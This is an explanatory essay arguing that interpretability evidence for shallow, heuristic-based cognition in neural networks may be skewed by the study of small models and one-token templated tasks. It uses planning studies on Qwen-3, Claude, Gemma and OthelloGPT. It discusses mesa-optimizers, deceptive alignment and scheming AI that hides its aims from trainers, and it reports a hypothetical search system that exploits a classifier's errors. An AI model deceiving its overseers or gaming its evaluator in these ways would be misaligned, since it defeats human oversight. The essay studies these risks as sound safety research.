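# Selection bias in interpretability evidence that neural networks think shallowly

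## The claim of shallow cognition and the doubt about its evidence

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network passes an input, such as a passage of text or a position in a board game, through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output. A training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are good enough. Because nobody writes the rules the network follows, its method is unknown when training ends, and researchers examine its internal computations to work it out. They study large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as well as much smaller networks that play games or do sums.

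Many of these studies arrive at a similar result. A network that looked as if it had learned a general method turns out to use a large collection of narrow rules, each right in some cases and wrong in others, whose combined effect is usually a good answer. The result bears on a worry about safety, namely that a network might contain a planner with aims of its own and hide those aims from the people who train it. The argument from the result to reassurance goes as follows:

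1. When researchers work out how a network performs a task, they usually find many simple rules and no internal search.
2. The networks and tasks that they have worked out are typical of the rest.
3. So neural networks consist mostly of simple rules.
4. A network that deceived its trainers would have to search internally for actions that serve an aim of its own.
5. So neural networks are unlikely to contain such a deceiver.

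People who argue that neural networks think shallowly usually don't state their assumption that the studied cases are typical. Without that assumption, their argument covers only the tasks that researchers have already reverse-engineered.

### Heuristics, look-ahead and search

In this literature, a heuristic is a simple learned rule by which a pattern in the input directly favours some output. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, jylin04 (2024), writing for a group of student researchers, reported that the network computes the state of the board with many independent rules, each concerned with a small part of it. Melanie Mitchell (2025) describes one of these rules in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. A certain neuron becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and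 tiles occupy B4 and C4, and its activity pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". Single rules fail in some positions, and some contradict each other, but their combined result is almost always right. Researchers call such a mechanism a bag of heuristics.

A network that searches instead generates several candidate plans or actions internally and compares them by some criterion before it settles on one. In one chess position, Black's king stands on g8 behind three unmoved pawns, no black piece guards the back rank, and White has a rook on the open e-file. Moving the rook to e8 is checkmate. A network could output that move without search, by recognising a pattern of a king in the corner, unmoved pawns and a rook on an open file that favours e8. It could also find the move by search, representing several candidate moves, working out Black's best reply to each, scoring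 the results and outputting the move with the highest score.

If we add a black knight on f6, it can capture a rook that moves to e8. A network using the crude pattern would still make the move and lose the rook, while one that compares lines of play would reject it. But behaviour alone does not show which method a network uses, because adding one rule to the pattern ("unless a knight covers the square") would also prevent the move.

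Look-ahead, a weaker notion than search, is an internal representation of a future step that causally affects the present output. The network has look-ahead if it represents the knight's capture before it outputs a move and erasing that representation changes the move, even if it considers only one line of play. Latent planning is planning inside a language model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, without appearing in the text it writes.

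Heuristics can be part of a search, because a search has to propose candidates, drop the bad ones early and score the rest, and heuristics can do all three. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a training programme for alignment researchers, argues that people looking for search in real networks should expect a "messy stack of heuristics" with some search-like abilities, closer to a grandmaster with one second to move than to a textbook algorithm.

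### The mesa-optimizer

The safety worry is about networks that search for ways to meet an objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search. The person who designed it by considering possible tools for the job was an optimizer, and so is the training procedure, which searches through possible weights. Training can sometimes produce a network that is itself an optimizer, called a mesa-optimizer, which searches for outputs that score well on its own objective.

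Nobody specifies the mesa-optimizer's objective, so it can differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. Going to doors and going to red things earn the same reward, and the difference shows only when the agent meets a blue door. In the extreme case, called deceptive alignment, a capable mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective behaves during training as if it had the right one, so its good behavior doesn't reveal the wrong objective.

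Under this definition, whether a network is a mesa-optimizer depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its behaviour, which is why interpretability findings matter to the debate. The link between search and danger is less certain than the definition implies. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives enough structure to expect a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. A network could therefore pursue something unwanted without using search, or use search and be harmless.

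### Who reasons this way

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, come close to making the whole argument. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less", where scheming means that an AI plans to escape and gain power while deceiving people into thinking it shares their interests. They argue that an AI has no true underlying goal but "simply learns a bunch of contextually-activated heuristics", and that people may or may not find it convenient to describe the result as a goal. They add that modern deep networks are "ensembles of shallower networks", which would have trouble implementing the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve.

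The essay as a whole depends little on either remark. It disputes a counting argument set out by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. In that argument, a great many goals would lead a model to scheme and few would lead it to behave well for honest reasons, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply with the case of a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers. The functions that fit those examples but fail on new sums vastly outnumber the functions that get new sums right, yet trained networks do generalise. They conclude that counting possibilities does not show what training will select, because the inference relies on a principle of indifference (equal probability for each outcome unless there is reason to think otherwise) that they reject.

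The line about heuristics comes from a section for readers who want to keep some form of that principle. Belrose later described the section as "an argument in the alternative". The line about shallow ensembles appears in a short list of points that the essay leaves for later. It concerns deep networks in general and doesn't mention how any of them performs a particular task.

Belrose and Pope could keep their conclusion even if someone found search in a neural network. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for several operation plans, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's odds of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. This system searches with an explicit inner objective, but they argue that giving it more candidates would not turn it into a schemer. They expect it to drift towards plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as having staff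 clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Doubts about interpretability evidence would therefore weaken only a supporting point in their argument.

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, bases her case on interpretability findings. She argues that the claim that language models build "world models", or causal and abstract internal models of how things work, is "not yet supported by strong evidence". In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she recalls that older image classifiers often relied on shortcuts instead of the general concepts their makers had hoped for. Her main recent example is OthelloGPT, and she adds that other papers have found similar collections of rules behind arithmetic and route-planning.

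Mitchell treats the finding about OthelloGPT as a conjecture that, as far as she knew, no peer reviewer had checked, and she thinks people probably mix heuristics with abstract models too. She also reports contrary evidence. Neel Nanda and collaborators used simple linear classifiers to read the board state from the network's activations with 99.5% accuracy, and they changed its predicted moves by editing that internal board. Mitchell and some colleagues tried to refute this result and failed. The students themselves wrote that they "cannot rule out" a single succinct algorithm in addition to the rules. Mitchell's essay does not discuss deception.

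Some of this caution was lost as the idea reached a wider public. In April 2025, Christopher Mims wrote an essay for the *Wall Street Journal*, *We Now Know How AI ‘Thinks’—and It’s Barely Thinking at All*, that draws on Mitchell and on work by Keyon Vafa of Harvard University. Vafa's team trained a model on turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan. The model gave usable routes with 99% accuracy, but the street map the team reconstructed from it contained impossible roads, and its performance collapsed when they closed 1% of the real ones. Mims concludes that today's systems are "Rube Goldberg machines full of ad-hoc solutions". In the essay he writes only that the bag of heuristics "seems possible", but the headline has no such qualification. His conclusion is about how near AI is to human-level intelligence, not whether it could deceive.

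Cal Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*, goes further towards the safety conclusion and writes that a deployed language model "doesn't plot or plan or learn". He reasons that the trained network is static and produces every word with the same computation. This argument is based on the network's architecture, so its strength doesn't depend on interpretability evidence.

The same holds for the theoretical argument in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. A search procedure uses computation each time it runs, and a trained network has a fixed amount of computation for each output. Whatever it uses to evaluate candidates is unavailable for better rules, so training should tend to produce something like a "diffuse bundle of heuristics". Many people expect training to find a search procedure instead, because such a procedure has a short description. The essay allows an exception for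 domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes. It also concedes that a very capable system could be lethal without search. A thermostat acts on the difference between the actual and desired temperatures without considering alternatives, and a far more capable controller might work the same way.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who disputes the essay's conclusion, also uses "search" more broadly, to mean any general method that takes in a problem and returns a solution, whether or not it lists candidates along the way. A network could therefore be searching in Wentworth's sense even if researchers find no list of scored moves inside it.

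Mitchell and Mims supply interpretability evidence but draw no conclusion about deception, while Belrose, Pope and Newport draw conclusions in that direction mostly on other grounds. The reading of the evidence is also disputed. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses recent results from the same field to argue against the view that language models merely use shallow correlations. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports on newer "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate text before they answer. Every researcher interviewed for the article, including Mitchell, accepted that negative findings, especially from smaller open models, may not carry over to the newest systems, which raises doubt about whether the studied cases are typical.

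### How an interpretability study proceeds

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual procedure in five steps. A much-studied example is the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a competent language model continues with "Mary".

The researchers first choose a model, a task it can do, and a set of prompts that pose the task. Here the prompts are many sentences of the same form with different names. The researchers then split the network into parts, usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position.

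Next, the researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect. For example, in the second prompt Mary might hand over the drink, which makes "John" the right continuation instead of "Mary". They record the model's internal activations during the second run and insert one of them into the first run. If the output shifts from "Mary" towards "John", the patched part carries information that the answer depends on. Repeating this test on many parts yields a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components that the researchers claim carries out the task.

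Describing what each part of the circuit does is less mechanical. Researchers form a hypothesis by intuition, design an experiment to test it, and revise. Sharkey and colleagues observe that papers rarely make this process explicit and present only the final description. Readers therefore do not learn which other mechanisms the researchers considered, or whether search was one of them.

Finally, researchers test the whole circuit. They measure its faithfulness, which is the share of the full model's performance on the task that remains when only the circuit is working. If the full model scores the right name higher by a margin of 4 units and the circuit alone does so by 3, faithfulness is 75%. Researchers also check that the circuit has no unnecessary parts and that nothing outside it matters for the task.

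The attention heads and layers in this procedure are convenient units, but a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. The common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space. This works as long as few features are active at once. Researchers learn a set of such directions, called a sparse dictionary, by training a small two-layer network on the model's activations. Its first layer turns an activation vector x into strengths f₁, f₂, f₃, …, nearly all zero, and its second layer rebuilds x approximately as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, where each d is a direction in the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activation it received, while a transcoder produces the activations of the next layer. The reconstruction error is the part of the activation that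 the sum fails to reproduce. With dictionary features as units, researchers can draw an attribution graph, which shows how the features influence each other and the output on one prompt.

Selection begins when researchers choose which tasks to study. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate interpretability research by running its code, and its list of studies to replicate gives an idea of the usual tasks: predicting an indirect object, completing an acronym, recognising that one year comes after another, supplying an argument name in a program's documentation, and resolving a pronoun. The methods narrow the selection further. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most current methods identify the computation behind one specific token, and behaviour that spans many tokens remains hard to analyse.

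### The streetlight

The streetlight effect means looking where it is easy to look and taking what turns up there as typical of the whole. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a street lamp because the light is better there.

Selection bias in the statistical sense is something narrower, an error in an estimate. It arises when the chance that a case enters the sample depends on the quantity that the sample is supposed to measure. Suppose that a share p of a network's behaviours rely on search, and that researchers manage to explain a fraction s of those behaviours and a fraction h of the others. Among the published explanations the share that report search will be

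ps / (ps + (1 − p)h).

If, for illustration, p = 30%, s = 10% and h = 60%, search would appear in about 7% of the cases in the literature, less than a quarter of its true share. More studies of the same kind would not correct the figure. If s and h are equal, the formula gives p, so the literature is right on average even if researchers can reach only a few behaviours. The estimate is biased only if search is more or less common among the behaviours they can reach than among the rest.

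Interpretability researchers have applied the streetlight image to their own field. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) use Stephen Casper's phrase "streetlight interpretability" to describe studying AI systems only under ideal conditions. They criticize papers for relying on a few convincing examples, and researchers for evaluating techniques mainly on toy models and tasks, which risks missing important phenomena that emerge only in more realistic settings. They do not say whether search is one of those phenomena.

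Under the heading "Streetlight Interpretability", Sharkey and colleagues write that the tasks studied so far were "deliberately selected to be simple to define and study mechanistically". They say this gives a misleading impression of how difficult it would be to find the circuit for an arbitrary task, and that attempts on arbitrary circuits have gone less well. They warn only that readers of the literature will underestimate how much work remains.

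The objection to the argument from heuristics needs a stronger claim, that the chosen tasks mislead about the depth of a network's cognition. That claim is true only if the behaviours nobody has analysed rely on look-ahead and search more often than those in the published circuits, or if the tools miss search that a network does run. Neither follows from the warning about difficulty. A behaviour might be hard to analyse because it uses ten thousand heuristics where a textbook case uses fifty.

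There is still some reason to suspect that networks that are easy to study also tend not to search. Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT on 20 million games from a simulator that made legal moves without any strategy. The network's only task was to predict a legal next move, so comparing plans would not have helped. That narrow, fully specified task also made the network attractive to analyze. The argument from heuristics to safety depends on whether this overlap is specific to OthelloGPT or common across the field.

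## How the choice of small models affects what is found

OthelloGPT has about 25 million parameters, the weights that training adjusts. GPT-2 small, the language model in which researchers traced the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John, has about 120 million. In 2024 Meta published the weights of a language model with 405 billion parameters, more than 3,000 times as many as GPT-2 small. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not disclose the sizes of their leading models. If only large networks plan, even careful studies of small ones will make planning seem rarer than it is.

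Researchers have practical reasons to study small models. Outsiders can patch a network's activations only if the developer publishes its weights. Small models also need little compute. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examined 36 language models of 14 to 410 million parameters on a laptop. Sparse dictionaries require further compute because each model needs its own, trained on up to billions of tokens. Few large models have published dictionaries, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) notes that circuit studies of open models above 8 billion parameters are still rare. That study recorded the answers of a model with 32 billion parameters but, for lack of dictionaries, could trace circuits only in models of up to 14 billion.

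### One family of models at five sizes

Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits in five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They define latent planning as having an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to produce that word at some point beyond the next token (forward planning) and to write words on the way that prepare for it (backward planning). Backward planning is a kind of look-ahead, but neither condition requires search, because a model can meet both while representing only one target.

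In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and erasing that representation may stop the model from answering correctly. That would be forward planning, but probably not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

The definition requires causation because a future word can be readable from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information. Zhichen Dong and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict, from activations at the end of a prompt, which animal a model would bring into the next sentence of a story. They took the classifiers' success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the test, then replaced those activations with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

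The main task uses the English article. "Someone who handles financial records is" should be followed by "an accountant", and the model has to write the article before the noun, so it can choose well between "a" and "an" only if the coming noun already influences the choice. In a second task, some animals leave a group ("There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there"), and the model should write "is" if one animal remains and "are" if more do. In the third, the model has to produce Spanish nouns, which need "el" or "la" in front.

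All five models wrote "a" more than 80% of the time when it was correct. When the right answer was "an", the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters still wrote "a", the next two did better as size increased, and only the 14-billion model passed 80%. On the second task, the two smallest models failed to produce "is", the 4-billion model scored just below chance, and the two largest made no mistakes. The small models could do the subtraction, since they still continued with the right number when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". But they couldn't use that number to choose the verb. In Spanish, correct use of "la" improved with size but never passed 60%, perhaps because Qwen-3 is not very good at Spanish.

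To check whether the coming noun drives the choice of article, Hanna and Ameisen looked for transcoder features that represent it, such as a feature for accounting. Setting these features to zero where a model had answered correctly lowered the probability of a correct "an". Where a model had answered wrongly, they raised the features to five times their normal strength, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Neither change did much where "a" was correct, which makes sense if "a" is the default. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

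The boost also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models had a connection from the noun to the article, but far fewer of the noun's features were active when the models failed than when they succeeded. Anyone who looked only at their answers would have missed this partial mechanism.

If Hanna and Ameisen had studied only the smallest model, they would have seen it answer "a" every time, which is right for 353 of their 458 descriptions (77%), and found few active features for the upcoming noun. They could reasonably have concluded that the model follows a frequency rule and does not look ahead. That would be true of the smallest model but not of one in the same family with 23 times as many parameters. They might also have published nothing, because circuit researchers usually pick tasks that their model can do, and a model that never writes "an" can't do this one.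 Small models can therefore bias the literature toward shallow mechanisms, either because researchers find a heuristic in them or because researchers leave out planning tasks that the models can't do.

Completing a rhyming couplet is a harder task, and even the largest of the five models, with 14 billion parameters, did little planning for it. Given the first line, the model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Its circuits show that it mostly finds the rhyme sound near the end of the second line, when features that mark the approaching end of a line become active and cause it to attend back to the first line.

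Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is forward planning. But the words a model wrote after this change made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the words it had written without the change. Some circuits in the 14-billion-parameter model contained a feature for one specific word, such as "night", that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen take this as a sign of planning over short phrases and conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even at this size.

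They suggest that planning is hard to learn, so a model learns it only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce its training error. Ordinary pretraining also lowers the pressure to plan. If the model predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still sees the correct "an" before it has to predict the noun, so the mistake adds little to its training error. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own output instead of the correct text, which may push it harder towards planning. If this is right, a small model with only ordinary pretraining is a poor guide to the leading systems because of its training as well as its size.

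### Where a model keeps its rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not disclosed, showed more sign of planning when it wrote couplets. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although they had expected it to improvise until it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

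Lindsey and colleagues also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, often rebuilding the whole line to do so. After a first line about moonlight, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This is backward planning over a full line, which Hanna and Ameisen did not find in Qwen-3. Having two candidate words is also closer to search, though the experiments don't show the model comparing them by any criterion. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or their dictionary may have missed the plan.

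The difference between the Haiku and Qwen-3 results could come from the models' sizes, their training, or the different kinds of dictionary the two teams used. Outsiders cannot repeat the Haiku experiment to find out which, because Anthropic has not released the model. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) therefore devised a test that needs less compute and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took a model's average activations on lines that end in one rhyme, subtracted its average on lines that end in another, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations at a single token of a new prompt. Doing this at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme of the second line in every model.

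To see whether a model prepares for its rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word of the second, and asked the model to fill the gap. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that planning is present from 1 billion parameters upwards, though weaker in smaller models.

A difference in tests may explain why Hanna and Ameisen, by contrast, found no strong backward planning on couplets even at 14 billion parameters. They kept the new rhyme strengthened while checking whether the words leading up to it made it easier to reach, and the strengthening could hide a small contribution from those words. Maar and colleagues removed the strengthening, so their test could detect a weaker effect. Their change to the last word of the first line is harder to interpret. It may only alter the model's record of the word to rhyme with, which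 the model could use to choose a rhyme at the end of the second line. In that case, only the gap-filling test is evidence of a plan.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested separately what information a classifier can read from a model's activations and what information the model uses. They studied models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to predict the coming rhyme word from activations at the line break. In each family, these probes outperformed probes at the next position most clearly in the largest model. Based on this result alone, a researcher would conclude that models plan more at the line break as they grow.

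They then used activation patching, replacing the activations at the line break with those from a couplet whose first line ended in a different word. Gemma-3-27B then rhymed its second line with that word in 67% of samples. The other 13 models did so in at most 7%, even where a probe could read the rhyme well. Those models, including Llama-3.1-70B, took the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout. The samples come from only five pairs of prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is very wide.

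Model size cannot fully explain these differences. A 27-billion-parameter model moved its rhyme information to the line break, but a 70-billion-parameter model did not. Maar and colleagues also found strong effects at the line break in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma2, an older model that Ma and Rui did not test. A researcher would therefore have found a plan at the line break by choosing that model, but not by choosing the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3. The location of the rhyme information also does not settle whether a model plans. A model that keeps retrieving the rhyme from the first line could still choose its words to suit that rhyme, and Ma and Rui's patching does not test for this.

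Anthropic's later models provide clearer evidence of multi-step internal computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) identifies, for each word in the vocabulary, a direction in activation space that makes the model, on average, more likely to produce that word now or later. These directions make it possible to swap one concept for another inside the model. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model represents "spider" without writing it, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

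When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 became prominent at successively deeper layers. The same researchers also report backward planning in a couplet, where replacing the planned word "fight" with "light" changed the preceding word from "coming" to "morning". These results count against the view that such models only match surface patterns. They are not evidence of search, because in each case the model follows a single line of steps and the experiments don't show it comparing alternatives.

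### What carries over from one model to another

Interpretability researchers have no agreed rule for extending a finding from one model to the next. Trott points out that they cannot yet say what a representative sample of language models would look like. He proposes five respects in which a mechanism in one model might correspond to a mechanism in another:

- **Function:** components in both models do the same job.
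- **Development:** the components appear at a similar stage of training.
- **Position:** they sit at a similar depth in the network.
- **Relations:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they correspond to a similar region or geometric pattern in the space of weights or activations.

He tried two of these, development and position, on attention heads that attend to the previous token. His 36 models came from nine training runs at each of four sizes, each run with a different random start. At every size, the heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, though in larger models they appeared somewhat earlier and became stronger. Their depth in the network varied more, so a claim about when such heads develop would carry over to other models better than a claim about which layer contains them.

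Trott deliberately chose an easy case. Attending to the previous token is simple and helps almost any language model, so he expected even small ones to learn it. The results on planning are more mixed. Where planning succeeded, Hanna and Ameisen often found the same relation between components, with features for the planned word activating features for the words before it. They also observed that circuits for two-step factual questions in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 look similar to those in Claude. Findings about position generalize poorly, since some models use a rhyme stored at the line break and others go back to the rhyming word.

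All five of Trott's respects concern a mechanism that someone has found. The argument from heuristics to safety has to infer that large models do not search from the absence of search in small ones. This is riskier because a larger model can have the small model's mechanisms and others as well. For example, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 can have the same default towards "a" as the smallest model, plus a connection from the noun that overrides it.

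### The case for small models

Small models still have advantages as objects of study. Researchers can test a small network's components one by one and repeat the work on fresh training runs, and others can check the result. A thorough account of a network also gives stronger evidence that it does not search. If known rules explain nearly everything the network does, an undiscovered search could explain little of its behaviour. An account of a few circuits in a large model is weaker evidence because it leaves most of the model's behaviour unexplained. Hanna and Ameisen also could not have shown that planning grows with size without the models that failed, and results from the smallest Qwen-3 would be misleading only if it were studied alone.

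Small networks can also plan. Networks trained to play chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban contain look-ahead, although they are smaller than the Qwen-3 models that could not write "an". Hanna and Ameisen's explanation allows for this, because they think whether a model plans on a task depends on its capacity, on how complex and common the task is, and on how much planning would reduce its training error. A chess network can use all its weights for positions where the right move depends on later ones, whereas a small language model has to use its weights for everything people write. On most of that text, planning ahead to choose between "a" and "an" would do little to reduce its training error.

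## How the choice of tasks and prompts affects what is found

A network that can plan doesn't need to on most prompts, so what researchers find inside it depends on the tasks they give it. One popular task is to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call this indirect object identification, and traced how GPT-2 small does it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A short rule is enough: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

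They found 26 attention heads that together follow this rule. Some detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. Others use that signal at the end of the sentence to turn attention away from "John", and a last group attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output. The task doesn't require the model to look ahead, because the answer is already in the prompt. The circuit is so well known that GPT-5 can list its main types of head when asked. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces such an answer, which wrongly credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

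### Five conditions for a convenient task

According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the task has "the right shape" for study because the answer is a single token, the template varies in controlled ways, and earlier circuit work is available for comparison. Most tasks in circuit research are similar. A person can define the task, the answer is one token, the prompts fit a template, each prompt has a contrasting partner, and the model already answers correctly. Each condition makes experiments easier but also prevents researchers from observing some kinds of computation.

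Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm", so they knew in advance that a short rule would solve it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that starting from a chosen task relies on human concepts, and they suggest learning from the network itself how its work divides into tasks. People have no names for much of what a language model does. A model one-hundredth the size of GPT-3 beats humans at predicting the next token, so it must use regularities that people don't notice. If a model weighed several ways to end a paragraph, researchers would have no agreed right answer to score it against, and they would probably study something else.

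Limiting tasks to one-token answers matters most when studying search. A language model produces each token with one forward pass, a single run through its layers, and a circuit normally describes one such pass. Suppose a model writes out an analysis of a chess position in which it names three moves, works out a reply to each, rejects two of them and ends with "so I play Re8". That comparison took hundreds of forward passes, with the text serving as memory between them. A circuit for the final move might show only some attention heads copying "Re8" from an earlier line. Part of the comparison is readable in the text, but the model may also carry part of it from token to token in its activations, and an analysis of the last pass alone would miss the steps that produced that part.

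Templated prompts don't show what a model does when its usual shortcut fails. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Exactly one name occurs twice in every sentence, so the model can succeed by avoiding the repeated name, without working out who gives what to whom. After identifying the circuit, they wrote passages that repeat both names. In one, John and Mary go to the store, an extra sentence says that Mary had a good day, and then John gives away a bottle of milk. GPT-2 small preferred "John" 23% of the time on these passages, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. The model still preferred "Mary" in the other 77% of the altered passages, although discarding repeated names would leave it with no answer.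 Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand how it still chooses correctly.

Activation patching also needs a contrasting prompt, and it can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. Wang and colleagues made theirs by keeping the grammar and substituting three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice. Their circuit therefore explains why the model outputs "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it outputs a name at all. If a network had general machinery that listed options and scored them on every prompt, patching would pick out the parts that carry the particular options but could miss any part that works the same way on both prompts. Researchers might trace the chosen option to the output without finding the procedure that chose it. Planning tasks are also hard to pair, because a small change to a goal can alter every step of the plan, so the two texts no longer match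 word for word.

Finally, researchers prefer tasks that the model already does well. GPT-2 small, for example, gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. Selecting for success excludes searches that fail. If a chess network compares two lines of play and misjudges one, it gets the puzzle wrong and its search is left out of the data. Hanna and Ameisen found the weak link from noun to article in the mid-sized Qwen-3 models only because they also examined wrong answers. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* also examines the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, about a fifth of the total by the paper's scoring, but it keeps the template and the one-token answer.

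None of these conditions excludes every behaviour that relies on search, but several mild effects can combine into a large one. Suppose that behaviours that rely on search are 80% as likely to meet each condition as those that don't, and that the five conditions act independently. Such behaviours would then be about a third as likely to meet all five. If 30% of a network's behaviours relied on search, only about 12% of the studied ones would. The 80% is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure.

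### The standard set of tasks

*MIB*, a Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), lets researchers compare methods for finding circuits and internal variables on the same four tasks.

| Task | Example | Answer | Typical contrasting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | Mary | A third name replaces the second "John" |
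| Arithmetic | "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" | 91 | Other numbers |
| Multiple choice about colours | The prompt states that a box is brown, then asks for its colour | D | Options in another order or with other letters |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge | A grade-school science question with four options | A letter | Options in another order or with other letters |

Mueller and colleagues included the indirect-object and arithmetic tasks because researchers had studied them extensively, and the two multiple-choice tasks because few had studied them. They warn that repeated work on the same tasks can improve scores on a narrow set of inputs without improving the methods in general. But the answers to the multiple-choice tasks are single letters, so these tasks also keep the analysis within one forward pass.

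The way a model tokenizes numbers can determine whether it is tested on arithmetic. Llama-3.1 and GPT-2 represent a number such as 91 as one token, while Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 split it into digits. Mueller and colleagues therefore left arithmetic out of the circuit comparison for Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5. They also restricted subtraction to problems with positive results, to keep the answer to one token where possible. In the part of the benchmark that looks for internal variables, they discarded every example on which the model got either the original prompt or the contrasting prompt wrong.

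Mueller and colleagues test a two-step account of how the model answers the science questions, which seem the most likely of the tasks to reveal deeper thinking. In this account, the model first determines the position of the right option and then retrieves the letter at that position. They treat the first step as a lookup table from questions to positions and concentrate on the second. Any recall, reasoning or search about the science would take place in the first step, so their account could be entirely correct whichever of these the model used.

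*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a later contest in which teams submitted improved methods for the benchmark. Such contests help researchers choose between methods, but they also concentrate research on these four tasks.

### Othello, where rules are enough

A move in Othello is legal if the square is empty and a straight line of the opponent's discs runs from it to one of the player's own. The student researchers who studied OthelloGPT counted 1,036 such patterns, between 15 and 18 for each square. They tested single neurons as pattern detectors on 60,000 board positions and found 610 that each detect some group of patterns almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Neurons in three of the eight layers covered 75% of all the patterns at that standard.

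Switching off these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. Switching them off in the last layer raised it by 15%, so the neurons there suppress moves. Other neurons respond mostly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because corner and edge squares tend to become legal late in the game. Rules can also make up for each other's errors. For example, the rule about A4, B4 and C4 is sometimes active when it shouldn't be, and the network then gets those squares right only in later layers.

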